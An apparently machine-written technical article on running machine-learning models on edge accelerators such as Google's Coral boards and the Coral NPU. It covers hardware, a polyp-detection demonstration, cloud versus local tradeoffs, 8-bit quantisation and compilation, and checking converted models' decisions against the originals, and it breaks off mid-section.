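# Running machine-learning models on edge accelerators such as Google's Coral board: reliability and oversight

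## What an edge accelerator is and why a model is run on one

An edge accelerator is a small, low-power chip that runs a trained machine-learning model inside a local device, such as a camera, a phone or a hospital video unit, instead of on a server in a data centre. "Edge" refers to the edge of a network, where the data is produced. Google's Coral boards, on sale since 2019, are a well-documented example. Google advertised them early on for running software that marks possible polyps on the screen during a colonoscopy.

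A machine-learning model consists of a fixed series of calculations and a large set of adjustable numbers called weights. During training, a computer runs many examples through the model, measures how far each answer is from the right one, and adjusts the weights slightly each time to reduce the error. Inference is the use of the finished model. The device takes a new image, runs the calculations without changing the weights, and produces an answer, such as the coordinates of a rectangle around a suspected polyp. A developer may train a model once and not retrain it for a year, but inference on a video feed can run sixty times a second for as long as the camera is on. Edge accelerators are built to perform this repeated inference.

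Nearly all the arithmetic in inference consists of multiplying an input by a weight and adding the product to a running total. This step, called a multiply-accumulate, is repeated billions of times. An ordinary processor can do it, but uses much of its time and energy fetching instructions and moving numbers around. An accelerator has hundreds or thousands of multipliers that all work on the same clock tick. Makers state its speed in operations per second, counting each multiply-accumulate as two operations. A chip with 256 multipliers and a clock of one billion ticks per second is therefore rated at 512 billion operations per second.

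The names of these chips overlap confusingly. According to Google's *Frequently Asked Questions* about its newer design, a GPU (graphics processing unit) is the standard chip for training and also does bulk inference in data centres, a TPU (tensor processing unit) is Google's own data-centre accelerator, and an NPU (neural processing unit) is any processor specialised for inference on edge devices, where power is limited. By these definitions, the Edge TPU on the original Coral boards is an NPU.

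### The Coral line from 2019 to 2026

Google launched Coral in beta in March 2019, and *Coral moves out of beta* (Tank, 2019) announced a wider, global release that October. Its Edge TPU chip carries out 4 trillion operations a second and, according to Coral, uses half a watt for each trillion, or about 2 watts at full speed. The chip calculates only with 8-bit integers, so a developer must first convert a model's weights from the more precise decimal numbers used in training. The model must also be in TensorFlow Lite, a Google format for small devices.

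Buyers could get the chip as a USB stick for an existing computer, as a card for an expansion slot, or on the Dev Board, a complete single-board computer with its own processor, memory and network port. The core of the Dev Board is the System-on-Module, a detachable part measuring 40 by 48 millimetres that a manufacturer can buy in bulk and build into a product.

Coral's *Dev Board* page lists a speed of almost 400 images a second for MobileNet v2, a compact image classifier. That model needs about 0.3 billion multiply-accumulates per image, each counted as two operations, so 400 images a second requires about 240 billion operations a second, or 6% of the chip's rated 4 trillion. The rating is a maximum, and a real model may fall far short of it because multipliers sit idle while data arrives or when a layer is too small to use them all. Anyone choosing a chip therefore needs a measured speed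 for the model they plan to run.

In October 2025 Google changed course and published a chip design, the Coral NPU, instead of selling a chip. *Coral NPU* (Rutledge, 2025) introduces it as a full platform for low-power devices and wearables. Any chip maker may build the design, alter it and sell the result without paying a licence fee. Google says one motive was that users of the first boards wanted to run models from frameworks other than TensorFlow Lite. The design is based on RISC-V, an open standard for the basic instructions that a processor executes. CNX Software's *Google's open-source, RISC-V-based Coral NPU is integrated into Synaptics SL2610 Edge AI* describes its three parts: a small control core, a vector unit that applies one instruction to many numbers at once, and a matrix unit for the multiply-accumulates. The matrix unit, which matters most for neural networks, was unfinished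 at launch, and Google did not add its documentation until 20 October 2026.

Synaptics, an American chip company, was the first to build the Coral NPU into a chip, in its SL2610 family. The NPU and Synaptics' own Torq accelerator together reach 1 trillion operations a second, a quarter of what the 2019 Edge TPU offers on paper. But the new chip can run transformers, the type of model behind today's language systems, and it draws less power. *Astra SL2610 Series Development Kits* (Lobdell, 2026) puts typical active power use below 500 milliwatts when the main processor cores are controlling the chip. In March, Synaptics (2026) announced a limited-edition board with a small language model already installed. In May, at Google's developer conference, Synaptics (2026) showed the next version, by then named the Coralboard, with an object-detection model that followed jellyfish on a live stream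 from the Monterey Bay Aquarium and turned their movements into music.

By November 2026, all the boards Google presented to developers were Synaptics Coralboards, and none had an Edge TPU. The distributor DigiKey takes orders for the Coralboard SL, which runs Linux and has 2 GB of memory. According to Tung (2026), *神經處理單元之編譯器探討（１）*, the Coralboard SR, built around a much smaller microcontroller, was not yet on sale on 21 November.

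Some older Coral boards are still on sale, but it is unclear whether they have been discontinued. A German distributor's page, pi3g's *Coral SoM in stock 2026*, describes the System-on-Module as end-of-life and offers roughly the last 2,000. pi3g has an obvious reason to stress scarcity, but Botland, a retailer with none left to sell, had already marked the 1 GB Dev Board as discontinued on its *Google Coral Dev Board* page in March 2025. Google promises to post end-of-life notices on its product pages, yet neither Coral's *System-on-Module (SoM)* page in September 2025 nor the Dev Board page in March 2026 carried one. Other Edge TPU products were still easy to buy in June 2026, when the distributor Mouser had 807 of the small Dev Board Micro in stock at $88.40 each. This is good enough for a hobbyist, but a medical manufacturer may spend years on trials and approval before selling a single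 unit, so it should get written answers about supply and the length of software support before designing the module into a product.

### How wide the word "edge" is

The Coral NPU is at the small end of the range. Google set a target for it of 512 billion operations a second at about 6 milliwatts, for use in earbuds, smart glasses and watches. That target covers only the accelerator core, so it isn't directly comparable with the Edge TPU's 2 watts, which is for a finished chip. At the large end, people use the same term for a computer at a patient's bedside with a gaming graphics card, which can draw 300 watts, about 50,000 times the Coral NPU's target.

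Results from one end of the range of edge accelerators are a poor guide to the other. A graphics card can run a model with the same decimal numbers that its developers trained it with, so accuracy measured on the card is the model's accuracy before any conversion to 8 bits. The card also has gigabytes of memory, while the Coral NPU has 16 kilobytes of fast memory for data. Coral advises developers whose model does not fit into the cache of one Edge TPU to spread it over several chips. A team that moves to the smaller chip will often pick a smaller model, and then the published accuracy is for a different model. A detection time measured on an Edge TPU is also no guide to the detection time on a core with an eighth of its rated speed. Oversight varies too, since a bedside computer with a disk and a network port can store a log of everything it did, while a chip in an earbud mostly cannot.

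The same model can give different results even on chips of similar size. Billy Rutledge, the Google engineering director who introduced the Coral NPU, told Nass (2025), in *Synaptics and Google Partner on Open, Low-Power Endpoint AI*, that a developer who puts one model on 15 different chips needs 15 sets of conversion tools and gets "15 different results". He was promoting a common standard and offered no measurements, so the remark is weak evidence about how large the differences are. Google tells owners of the old boards that their existing models should run on Coral NPU hardware as they are or with minimal conversion, but a model that runs on a new chip can still give different answers there.

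### What a server gives its operator

A company that ships a model inside a device has to build or give up several kinds of control that it would get without extra work if it ran the model on its own server.

| On the operator's server | On devices in the field |
|---|---|
| There is one copy of the model, on a machine that the operator controls. | Every customer has a copy, in a box that someone can open. |
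| All users get the same version, and a correction reaches them at the same moment. | Several versions run side by side, because a device that is offline keeps the old one. |
| The server can log every query and every answer. | A log exists only if the maker built one, and the maker sees it only if the device sends it. |
| The operator decides who may put questions to the model and can close an account. | Whoever has the device can feed it whatever they like, unless the maker adds a lock. |
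| The operator can switch the model off for everybody. | The model keeps running until a command or a technician reaches each device. |

Running the model on a server also has drawbacks. A single copy is a single point of failure, so a bad update or an outage reaches every hospital at once. A full log of queries to a medical model also contains patient data, which the operator has to protect. Still, the server's advantages in the list are why running a model locally needs a reason, and why the usual reasons (speed, bandwidth and privacy) are worth checking against a real case.

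### The Virgo demonstration

Virgo Surgical Video Solutions makes a recorder, about the size of a home router, that plugs into a hospital's endoscopy equipment and captures video of procedures. In 2019 it used a Coral Dev Board to add live polyp detection and showed the result at Digestive Disease Week, a large gastroenterology meeting. According to Coral, a team of five built it in five weeks, with a detection model trained on part of Virgo's video archive. At the booth, an engineer guided an endoscope through an artificial colon, and a blue rectangle framed each simulated polyp on the screen while it was in view.

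This was a demonstration of speed and convenience. The account doesn't report how many of the simulated polyps the software missed, or how often it drew a rectangle where there was no polyp. Its only error rate is a gastroenterologist's estimate that doctors working without such software have "up to a 3% miss rate". A model colon is also an easier test than a real one, because it may lack the fluid, debris and moving folds, and somebody has put the polyps there to be found. Virgo's chief executive, Matt Schwartz, had no timeline for trials on people. Yet when Tank listed Coral's customers a few months later, he described the product as a system that "helps doctors improve the accuracy of endoscopies", a stronger claim than the account of the demonstration supports.

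Virgo's recorder handles 1080p video (1,920 by 1,080 pixels) at up to 60 frames a second, and its files can reach 2 GB per procedure. Schwartz said that with this much data, real-time polyp detection in the cloud was not possible. On the Coral board, detection took about 17 milliseconds.

At 60 frames a second, a new frame arrives every 16.7 milliseconds. If the board really needs 17 milliseconds for each frame and handles them one at a time, it processes 58.8 frames a second and has to skip about one in fifty, which no doctor would notice. But "about 17 milliseconds" may simply be the frame interval rounded up, meaning that the board kept pace with the video. Coral's account does not break the figure down, so it is unclear whether the 17 milliseconds include the time to capture the frame, shrink it to the size the model accepts and draw the rectangle.

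### Could the cloud have done it?

Uncompressed 1,920 × 1,080 video at 60 frames a second, with the usual 24 bits of colour per pixel, needs a bandwidth of about 3 billion bits a second. The Dev Board's network port carries one billion, so Schwartz would be right if Virgo had to send raw video.

But the video can be compressed before it is sent, as Virgo's file sizes show. If a two-gigabyte file, or 16 billion bits, covers a 25-minute procedure, the average rate is about 11 million bits a second, about 280 times less than the raw stream. For a 15-minute procedure with the same file size, the rate would be 18 million. Live compression is less efficient than compression done afterwards, so a real system might need two or three times as much, and a hospital with ten examination rooms would need ten times that. An ordinary business connection could handle all of this. Heavy compression blurs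 fine detail, which could matter for a flat, pale lesion, and that is a better technical objection to the cloud than the volume of data.

Delay is the more serious problem. For each frame, a cloud system has to compress the image, send it, decompress it at the far end, run the model and send the coordinates back before the equipment in the room can draw the rectangle. Distance accounts for little of this time. Light in optical fibre travels about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so a data centre 500 kilometres away adds 5 milliseconds for the round trip. Compression and busy network links add more, and the amount varies.

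A system can keep up with 60 frames a second despite a long delay, so the frame rate alone does not show that processing must be local. The equipment can send a new frame every 16.7 milliseconds while earlier ones are still on their way. If the whole trip to the server and back takes 100 milliseconds, the server still processes every frame, but the rectangle lags six frames behind the picture. That hardly matters while the doctor holds the endoscope steady. When the tip moves quickly, the rectangle will trail the polyp or appear after the polyp has gone, and Coral's account rightly gives the endoscope's rapid movement as a reason for local processing. A trial would have to determine how much lag a doctor can tolerate.

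CADDIE, a product of the endoscope maker Olympus, is computer-aided detection (CADe) software. Like Virgo's demonstration, it marks suspected polyps on the live image during the examination, but its model runs on a remote server. Odin Vision, a university spin-off that Olympus later bought, developed CADDIE, according to NVIDIA's *Greater Scope*. The Food and Drug Administration, the American regulator of medical devices, cleared it in July 2024 (Olympus, 2025), and Olympus' *First Cloud-Based AI Endoscopy System for Colonoscopy Receives FDA Clearance* (2024) describes it as the first cloud-based product of its kind.

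The EAGLE trial randomly assigned patients to a standard colonoscopy or one with CADDIE. Olympus (2026) reports a primary analysis of 841 patients examined by 22 doctors at eight centres in four European countries. The share of patients with at least one detected adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, was 7.3 percentage points higher with CADDIE. A gain of that size would be hard to explain if network delay had made the rectangles lag too far behind the polyps to be useful, and with eight centres in the trial, a single hospital with special wiring could not account for it.

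The manufacturer wrote this summary of its own product, and it uses the phrase "real-time performance" without giving a figure in milliseconds. The trial compared colonoscopy using the product with colonoscopy without any software, so it doesn't show whether a device in the room would have helped the doctors more. The evidence is still enough to show that Schwartz was wrong about what is possible, though his statement may have been fair about what a five-person company could rent and rely on in 2019.

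Olympus also markets its cloud system by citing the advantages of a server. Hospitals need less hardware and can pay by subscription, and Surgical Robotics Technology's *Odin Medical Ltd. Receives FDA 510(k) Clearance for Cloud-Based AI Endoscopy System* adds that the maker can update the software remotely.

The case for running the model locally then rests largely on the network connection. A local device has a short, steady delay and keeps working if the hospital's connection fails during a procedure. How much this matters depends on what happens when the model's output stops. The FDA's statement of CADDIE's intended use makes the gastroenterologist responsible for reviewing each marked area and confirming whether a polyp is there. If the markings disappear for ten minutes, the doctor is performing an ordinary colonoscopy, perhaps slightly less well if she has come to rely on them. Another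 of Coral's early customers, Care.ai, was building a device that alerts hospital staff when a patient falls. Nobody else is watching the patient, so if the device relied on a connection that failed, a patient who fell would be left on the floor unnoticed.

The other reason in Coral's account is privacy. With the detector on the board, all the processing takes place in the room with the patient, and the data can stay there if the hospital or the patient requires it. However, Virgo's recorder already relied on the cloud to trim long recordings for download after the procedure, and the company had captured more than 60,000 procedure videos, some of which it used to train the detector. Local detection removes one reason to send video out of the building, but a hospital that wants to keep its footage inside also has to ask about the recording, the editing and the training data.

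## Converting a trained model to run on the accelerator

A developer usually trains a model on a graphics card, using 32-bit decimal numbers (FP32) and a framework such as PyTorch. The Edge TPU cannot run the resulting file. To get the model onto the chip, the developer has to choose an architecture (the arrangement of the model's layers) that the chip supports, replace the decimal numbers with 8-bit integers, compile the result into instructions for the chip, and load the compiled file onto the device.

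A PyTorch model also has to pass through several file formats. Wegner, Heublein and colleagues (2026), in *GenAI for Energy-Efficient and Interference-Aware Compressed Sensing of GNSS Signals*, converted theirs from PyTorch to ONNX, an exchange format for neural networks, then to TensorFlow and then to TensorFlow Lite before compiling it for a Coral Dev Board Mini. Changing formats can itself reduce accuracy. Gherasim and García Sánchez (2025), in *Hardware optimization on Android for inference of AI models*, converted five image classifiers from PyTorch to LiteRT, the current name of TensorFlow Lite, and found that accuracy fell by 0.8 to 1.8 percentage points before any quantisation.

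### Choosing an architecture the chip can run

Coral's *TensorFlow models on the Edge TPU* lists 40 operations that the chip supports, some only under certain conditions. The developer must also fix the size of every array of numbers before compiling, so a model compiled for 320-by-320-pixel images accepts no other size.

The safest choice is a model that already compiles, such as MobileNet. The developer can retrain it on new images and it will still compile, because retraining changes the weights but not the structure.

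Other designs may need large changes. *Transformer Redesign for Late Fusion of Audio-Text Features on Ultra-Low-Power Edge Hardware* (2025) describes a model that recognises emotions in speech on the Coral Dev Board Micro. A transformer compares every part of a recording with every other part, which would require about 248,000 comparisons for 498 time steps. Layers that need less computation shorten the recording to 32 steps before it reaches the transformer, which reduces the number of comparisons to about 1,000. Bestari and Zulfa (2026), in *Real-Time Conveyor Belt Defect Detection via Edge TPU-Accelerated YOLOv11 on Raspberry Pi*, replaced the exact outlines around belt tears and holes in their training images with rectangles because the compiler did not support the layers that predict outlines.

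### Turning decimals into 8-bit integers

An 8-bit integer has only 256 possible values. Quantisation spreads them evenly over the range of decimals that occur in one part of the model. The rule for turning a stored integer back into a decimal is:

r = S(q − Z)

Here q is the stored integer, from −128 to 127, and r is the decimal it stands for. The scale S is the distance between neighbouring values of r, and the zero point Z is the integer that stands for zero.

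Suppose the decimals run from −1 to 3. The 256 integers have 255 gaps between them, so S = 4/255, or about 0.0157. The lowest decimal, −1, is 63.75 steps below zero, which rounds to 64. The lowest integer is −128, so Z = −128 + 64 = −64. To store 0.7, the converter divides it by S to get about 44.6, rounds this to 45 and adds Z, which gives −19. Converting −19 back gives 45 × 4/255, or about 0.706. For any number inside the range, the error is at most half a step, or about 0.008.

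The chip multiplies and adds the integers directly. Weights normally have a zero point of 0, so the running total for one output of a layer is:

total = Σ q_w × (q_x − Z_x) + q_b

The q_w are the stored weights, the q_x are the stored inputs with zero point Z_x, and q_b is a stored constant called the bias. One product can reach 127 × 255 = 32,385, well above the 8-bit limit of 127, so the chip keeps the total in a 32-bit integer, which can hold the sum of more than 60,000 such products. The bias is also a 32-bit integer, as in the converted files that *Does synthetic pre-training pay off on a microcontroller?* (2026) describes.

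The next layer needs 8-bit inputs, so the chip has to rescale the total. One unit of the total is worth S_w × S_x, the scales of the weights and the inputs multiplied together, and one unit of the output is worth S_y. This gives:

q_y = Z_y + round(total × S_w × S_x / S_y)

With a weight scale of 0.005, an input scale of 0.0157 and an output scale of 0.05, an integer total of 5,000 represents 0.3925. Rescaling gives 7.85, which rounds to 8 and represents 8 × 0.05 = 0.40 in the next layer. The chip sets any result above 127 to 127, and any result below −128 to −128. Because the rescaling factor is a fraction, integer chips approximate it by multiplying by a whole number and shifting the binary digits. Chips can round differently during rescaling, so the same quantised file can give slightly different answers on two devices.

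The final output is also coarse. In the files from *Does synthetic pre-training pay off on a microcontroller?*, the output scale is 1/256, so every confidence score is a multiple of about 0.0039. Alarm thresholds of 0.501 and 0.503 therefore have the same effect.

### Choosing the calibration data

The converter can read the range of the weights from the model file. The range of the values that pass between layers depends on the input, so the developer runs sample inputs through the model and the converter records the values that occur. Bestari and Zulfa used 200 training images for this calibration. *Real-Time In-Cabin Driver Behavior Recognition on Low-Cost Edge Hardware* (2025) recommends 200 to 500, drawn from all classes and lighting conditions.

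If the calibration samples are too uniform, the range is too narrow. With a range of −1 to 3, a value of 5 becomes 127, the highest integer, which represents 2.996 in the next layer. Larger values also become 127, so a strong signal and a very strong one can produce the same input to that layer. For an endoscopy model, this could happen if the team calibrated on clean, evenly lit frames and the device later processed frames with glare from the endoscope's lamp.

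A single outlier instead makes the range too wide, which loses precision. If one calibration image stretches the range to between −1 and 100, the step between representable values grows to about 0.4, and 0.3 and 0.5 are both rounded to 0.396.

The calibration samples must also go through the same preparation as live images. *AIPC* (Su, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a report on converting models for Qualcomm's chips, warns that a mismatch can severely reduce accuracy. If the model expects pixel values between 0 and 1 but the calibration script supplies values from 0 to 255, the input scale becomes 1. Every live pixel value then rounds to either 0 or 1, and the image loses its intermediate shades.

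Coral says the samples need not include every class, as long as they have the same data range and a similar style. Including every class is still sensible, because it takes almost no extra effort and an object from an omitted class may produce unusually large values deep inside the model.

### Quantising after training or during it

The method described so far, post-training quantisation, works on a finished model and needs no labelled data. In quantisation-aware training, the developer adds simulated rounding to the model and trains it further. The training program keeps the weights as 32-bit decimals to allow small adjustments, but calculates each answer with rounded values. Training can then find weights that tolerate rounding. The extra training requires labelled data, computing time and some tuning. Coral recommends this method as generally more accurate, but also says that converting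 to 8 bits does not significantly affect accuracy.

Vergani, Utaegbulam and colleagues tested both methods on a Coral USB Accelerator in *Physics at the Edge* (2026). They trained four well-known architectures to sort simulated images of particle collisions into three classes. They measured accuracy on 5,000 test images and gave each class equal weight, so guessing would score 33.3%.

| Model | Original, FP32 | Quantised after training, before compiling | The same, on the Edge TPU | Quantisation-aware training, before compiling | The same, on the Edge TPU |
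|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InceptionV3 | 87.5% | 87.1% | 87.1% | 88.1% | 88.2% |
| DenseNet-169 | 83.6% | 70.1% | 80.1% | 81.2% | 56.1% |
| ResNet-50V2 | 79.3% | 66.9% | 61.5% | 67.5% | 46.2% |
| EfficientNetV2B0 | 80.2% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 53.9% | 33.4% |

Before compilation, all four models scored higher with quantisation-aware training than with ordinary post-training quantisation, though for ResNet-50V2 the difference barely exceeded the statistical uncertainty of half a point. On the chip, quantisation-aware training gave far worse results than post-training quantisation for DenseNet-169 and ResNet-50V2. The compiled file should do essentially the same integer arithmetic as the quantised one, so quantisation does not explain the drops of 21 and 25 points or the 10-point rise of DenseNet-169. Google has not published the compiler's code, and Vergani and colleagues could not find the cause.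 They also trained each model only once, so another run might give different numbers.

Post-training quantisation is enough if the compiled model's accuracy loss, measured on the chip, is small enough for the product to tolerate. InceptionV3 passed that test, so it needed no further training. If the loss is too large, quantisation-aware training is worth trying, but the developer has to measure the gain on the device, because a gain measured on a workstation may disappear on the device.

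EfficientNetV2B0 failed both ways, putting every image in the same class. It contains elements known to quantise badly, including a smooth activation function called Swish and blocks that reweight a layer's channels. EfficientNet-Lite, a variant for integer chips, omits both. In such a case, changing the architecture is more likely to help than more training.

### Compiling for the Edge TPU

The compiler is a command-line program for Linux PCs. It works from the model's input towards its output, packing operations into a single block for the chip until it reaches one that the chip does not support. The device's ordinary processor (CPU) runs that operation and everything after it, even if the chip supports all the later ones, because the compiler can split a model only once. Developers for Axis network cameras use the same compiler, and Axis' *Optimization Tips* gives them the same warning.

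The position of unsupported operations therefore matters more than their number. In Bestari and Zulfa's belt detector, the CPU only removes duplicate rectangles at the end. An unsupported operation in the third layer would leave the accelerator idle for nearly the whole model. Coral warns that running even a small fraction of a model on the CPU can make inference ten times slower, and that the percentage of operations on the accelerator does not indicate the model's speed. *Real-Time In-Cabin Driver Behavior Recognition on Low-Cost Edge Hardware* adds that splitting a model between the accelerator and the CPU makes the delay vary from frame to frame. The paper's model compiled completely and ran at about 25 images a second on a Coral Dev Board.

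Quantisation can also split a model. If the TensorFlow Lite converter has no integer version of an operation, it leaves that operation in floating point by default, and the Edge TPU compiler stops assigning operations to the accelerator at that point. Developers can set the converter to report an error instead, so that they find the problem before compiling.

### What fits in memory, and what running over costs

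Coral's documentation page *Edge TPU Compiler* gives the chip's memory as roughly 8 MB. The model's program takes up some of this, and the page's sample output shows 6.91 MiB left for parameters, enough for about 7 million 8-bit weights. The compiler allocates this space one layer at a time and doesn't split a layer's weights between the chip and the host computer. For every image, the chip has to fetch any weights that didn't fit from the host. The compiler reports their total size as "Off-chip memory used", which should be zero for full speed.

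*Improving inference time in multi-TPU systems with profiled model segmentation* (Villarrubia, Costero and colleagues, 2025) found that transferring weights stored outside the chip quickly becomes the bottleneck. The USB Accelerator's link carries at most 5 billion bits a second, so each megabyte of these weights adds at least 1.6 milliseconds per image.

Vergani and colleagues measured times that fit this estimate. DenseNet-169 took 66 milliseconds on a laptop CPU and ResNet-50V2 took 39, but on the Edge TPU DenseNet-169 took only 21 while ResNet-50V2 still took 39. Neither model fits on the chip, and ResNet-50V2 has about 11 million more weights, which take at least 17.6 milliseconds to transfer. That is close to the 18.4-millisecond gap between the two models on the Edge TPU. Other differences between the models may contribute, so this is only a rough check.

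On the Dev Board Mini, the chip connects over USB 2.0, which carries at most 480 million bits a second. A single megabyte of model data over the chip's memory limit would take at least 16.7 milliseconds to transfer, which is the full interval between frames in video at 60 frames a second.

If a developer splits an oversized model across several Edge TPUs, each chip runs one part of the model and passes its output to the next. Coral suggests one chip for every 6 MB of model, so a 20 MB model would use four.

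### Loading the compiled file

The device needs a matching version of the Edge TPU runtime, the software that passes models and images to the chip. A newer runtime can run files compiled for older versions, but an older runtime can't run files compiled for newer ones and prints an error. For devices that nobody can update, the developer can tell the compiler to target an older runtime.

The first inference is always slower because the runtime has to copy the weights onto the chip. When two models alternate on one chip, each normally overwrites the other's weights, so the runtime has to copy them again at every switch. Compiling the models together avoids this by giving each a fixed share of the memory, though the second model may get too little.

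The compiler itself has barely moved. Coral's *July updates* announced version 16 in 2021, and Vergani and colleagues still used version 16 in 2026.

### Measured speed and accuracy on other tasks and chips

InceptionV3, the one model in the particle-physics test that kept its accuracy, took 40 milliseconds per image on the Edge TPU, or 25 images a second. That is less than half the frame rate of Virgo's endoscopy recorder. The laptop's CPU took 51 milliseconds at its best, and a gaming graphics card took 8.5. Vergani and colleagues estimated that the Edge TPU used about a sixth as much energy as the graphics card, but they calculated its use from the chip's nominal 2 watts instead of measuring it. The other processors ran the unquantised FP32 model, so part of the difference comes from quantisation.

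Bestari and Zulfa's detector processed 30 to 40 images a second at 320 by 320 pixels on a Raspberry Pi 5 with a Coral USB Accelerator, and about 10 without the accelerator, using PyTorch. At 640 by 640 pixels, it processed about 10 images a second with the accelerator and about 20 on the CPU alone with ONNX Runtime, which is faster than PyTorch for this purpose. Adding an accelerator can therefore slow a system down, so it is worth testing the CPU with well-optimised software before buying an accelerator.

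Bestari and Zulfa also report "minimal degradation" from quantisation, but the detection score they cite, 0.764, is the one they give for the model at the end of training, and they give no separate score for the 8-bit version. *LAD-BNet* (2025), which describes a model that forecasts energy demand on a Coral board, reports that quantisation shrank the model's file from 980 to 272 kilobytes and raised its forecasting error by 0.15%. The claimed speed gain of 8 to 12 times comes from other publications.

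Gherasim and García Sánchez ran a broader comparison on a Samsung tablet with a Qualcomm chip, whose NPU can also calculate with decimals:

| Model | Task | FP32 model | 8-bit model |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | classification | 68.8% correct | 66.0% correct |
| ResNet-50 | classification | 79.1% correct | 78.8% correct |
| YOLOv8, five sizes | detection | baseline | 6.1 to 7.5 points lower |

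The detectors lost much more accuracy than the larger classifiers. A detector has to draw a box around an object as well as name it, and Gherasim and García Sánchez think this makes it more sensitive to lost numerical precision. The largest YOLOv8 lost about as much accuracy as the smallest, so choosing a bigger detector would not have helped. A polyp detector does the same kind of work, so a team can't assume it will survive conversion as well as a published classifier did. Another 8-bit version of ResNet-18, which differed only in also using integers for its input and output, ran at full speed but classified only 0.08% of the images correctly.

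The speed gain from quantisation depends on hardware built for integer arithmetic. On the tablet's NPU, quantisation cut ResNet-18's time per image from 1.2 to 0.6 milliseconds. *SIDE* (2026), a system that detects forged sensor readings, had a version with 8-bit weights that ran without an accelerator. Its file was a third of the original's size, but it took 64% longer to run and accuracy fell from 99.98% to 98.2%.

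Older work on the Edge TPU reached a similar conclusion about model size. In *Exploring Deep Neural Networks on Edge TPU*, Hosseininoorbin, Layeghy and colleagues (2021) classified cattle behaviour from motion-sensor data and got similar accuracy on the Edge TPU and two CPUs. The Edge TPU used less energy than a small CPU only within a narrow range of model sizes.

### The tools for the Coral NPU

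The newer Coral NPU needs the same steps with different tools. Google's documentation lists the LiteRT converter, then a Coral compiler based on MLIR, a widely used toolkit for building compilers. A file compiled for the Edge TPU contains a block that only an Edge TPU can run, so a team that changes chips has to go back to the uncompiled model and measure accuracy again. Google publishes the Coral NPU project's code, which should give developers a better chance of tracing an unexplained drop in accuracy than Vergani and colleagues had.

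### What to record for each build

Each of these steps can change the model's behaviour, so a team needs a record of every compiled file it ships.

| Item | What to keep |
|---|---|
| Source weights | The FP32 model file from which the conversion started |
| Calibration set | The sample inputs themselves and the code that prepared them |
| Compiler version | The versions and settings of the converter and the compiler, with the compiler's log of which operations run on the chip |
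| Runtime version | The version installed on the devices that will run the file |
| File hash | A short fingerprint calculated from the contents of the compiled file |

A technician can use the hash to check whether a device holds the file that the team tested, but not whether two different files behave alike. *Does synthetic pre-training pay off on a microcontroller?* reports that converting the same weights thirteen times produced thirteen different hashes, but the same accuracy each time. A team that rebuilds an old model from its original inputs should therefore expect a new hash, and it needs to archive the compiled file as well as the build instructions.

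## Checking that the device gives the same answers as the original model

Developers usually accept a converted model if its accuracy on a test set is close to the original's. But two models can reach the same accuracy by getting different cases right. If converting a medical model corrects 100 of the original's errors and introduces 100 new ones, accuracy stays the same, although 200 patients would get a different answer.

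The flip rate counts these changes. It is the share of inputs on which the converted model decides differently from the original:

flip rate = (errors fixed + errors introduced + wrong answers replaced by other wrong answers) / inputs

change in accuracy = (errors fixed − errors introduced) / inputs

Accuracy puts only loose limits on the flip rate. Two models agree whenever both are right, so their flip rate cannot exceed the sum of their error rates. It also cannot be lower than the difference between those rates. Vergani and colleagues' particle-physics classifier, InceptionV3, was wrong on 12.5% of images before conversion and 12.9% on the Edge TPU, so its flip rate could be anything from 0.4% to 25.4%.

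### How many decisions change when accuracy does not

In *One Checkpoint, Four Converters*, Rane (2026) converted four image classifiers and one text classifier with four common tools: LiteRT, ONNX Runtime, NVIDIA's TensorRT and ExecuTorch, which converts PyTorch models for phones. Rane followed each tool's documentation and compared every decision with the original model's, using 7,854 photographs for the image classifiers and 1,938 sentences for the text classifier. All the converted models received the same prepared input, so differences in image resizing could not account for a changed decision.

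The 34 conversions that kept full FP32 precision changed no decisions. The loss of 0.8 to 1.8 points that Gherasim and García Sánchez reported between PyTorch and LiteRT is therefore not an inevitable result of changing formats. One possible cause is a difference in how the images were prepared.

The 8-bit conversions changed some answers. With ONNX Runtime, ResNet-50's answer changed on 4.07% of the photographs, or about 320, while accuracy fell by only 0.15 percentage points. The conversion fixed 102 errors and introduced 114. The other 104 or so changes replaced one wrong answer with another.

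The last column of the table below shows how often two 8-bit versions of the same model gave different answers after Rane calibrated them on different samples.

| Model | Tool | Flip rate | Change in accuracy | Disagreement between two calibrations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | ONNX Runtime | 4.07% | −0.15 points | 3.44% |
| ResNet-50 | LiteRT | 2.42% | −0.42 points | 1.60% |
| ResNet-50 | TensorRT | 8.11% | −1.86 points | 6.57% |
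| DeiT tiny, a small transformer | LiteRT | 3.65% | −0.06 points | 4.16% |
| MobileNetV3 Large | LiteRT | 10.68% | −2.76 points | 9.63% |
| MobileNetV3 Large | TensorRT | 73.07% | −55.35 points | 76.17% |
| EfficientNet-B0 | LiteRT | 17.44% | −9.60 points | 12.29% |
| EfficientNet-B0 | TensorRT | 98.13% | −84.25 points | 93.54% |

For ResNet-50, LiteRT changed fewer of the original model's decisions than ONNX Runtime did, but it lost more accuracy. A team that chose between the two tools by accuracy would therefore pick ONNX Runtime, the one that changed more decisions.

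MobileNetV3 and EfficientNet lost accuracy with all four tools, by 2.6 to 84 points. Any accuracy test would catch most of these failures. The results are consistent with the collapse of EfficientNetV2B0 on the Edge TPU and show that even a network designed for phones can convert badly.

Rane drew two sets of 256 calibration images and built each 8-bit model twice, once with each set. The two ONNX Runtime versions of ResNet-50 disagreed with each other on 3.44% of the photographs, almost as often as one of them disagreed with the original. A flip rate therefore applies only to the file it was measured on, and a team that rebuilds a model with new calibration images has to measure it again.

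In the accurate conversions, most flips occurred on images with a small margin, which is the gap between a model's two highest probabilities. In one typical case, the original ResNet-50 gave a photograph a 14% chance of showing a golden retriever and a 12% chance of showing a cocker spaniel, while the LiteRT version gave the retriever 12% and the spaniel 16%. For DeiT tiny, 84% of LiteRT's flips were in the tenth of the images with the smallest margins.

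The 8-bit versions of MobileNetV3 and EfficientNet were badly damaged and also changed many answers about which the original models were confident. Rane had predicted before the experiment that small margins would identify the flips in every 8-bit conversion, and the prediction failed for these two models. If a converted model changes an answer about which the original was confident, the conversion may therefore be faulty.

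Rane ran LiteRT and ExecuTorch on a PC processor, not on a phone or an Edge TPU, and tested only 20 of the image models' 1,000 categories. The tools' default settings may also give worse results than a carefully tuned conversion. The exact percentages may not apply to another product, but errors can cancel out with any model.

### The same 8-bit file on different chips

The same 8-bit file may behave differently on different hardware. Google's *LiteRT 8-bit quantization specification* allows for hardware that deviates slightly from its rules and states that hard guarantees are impossible.

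Shin (2026), in *Is INT8 Portable?*, ran the same quantised ResNet-50 on several processors and counted how many of 1,000 images two processors put in the same category. The quantisation scales were fixed in the model file, so the processors differed mainly in their integer kernels, the low-level routines that do the integer arithmetic and rounding.

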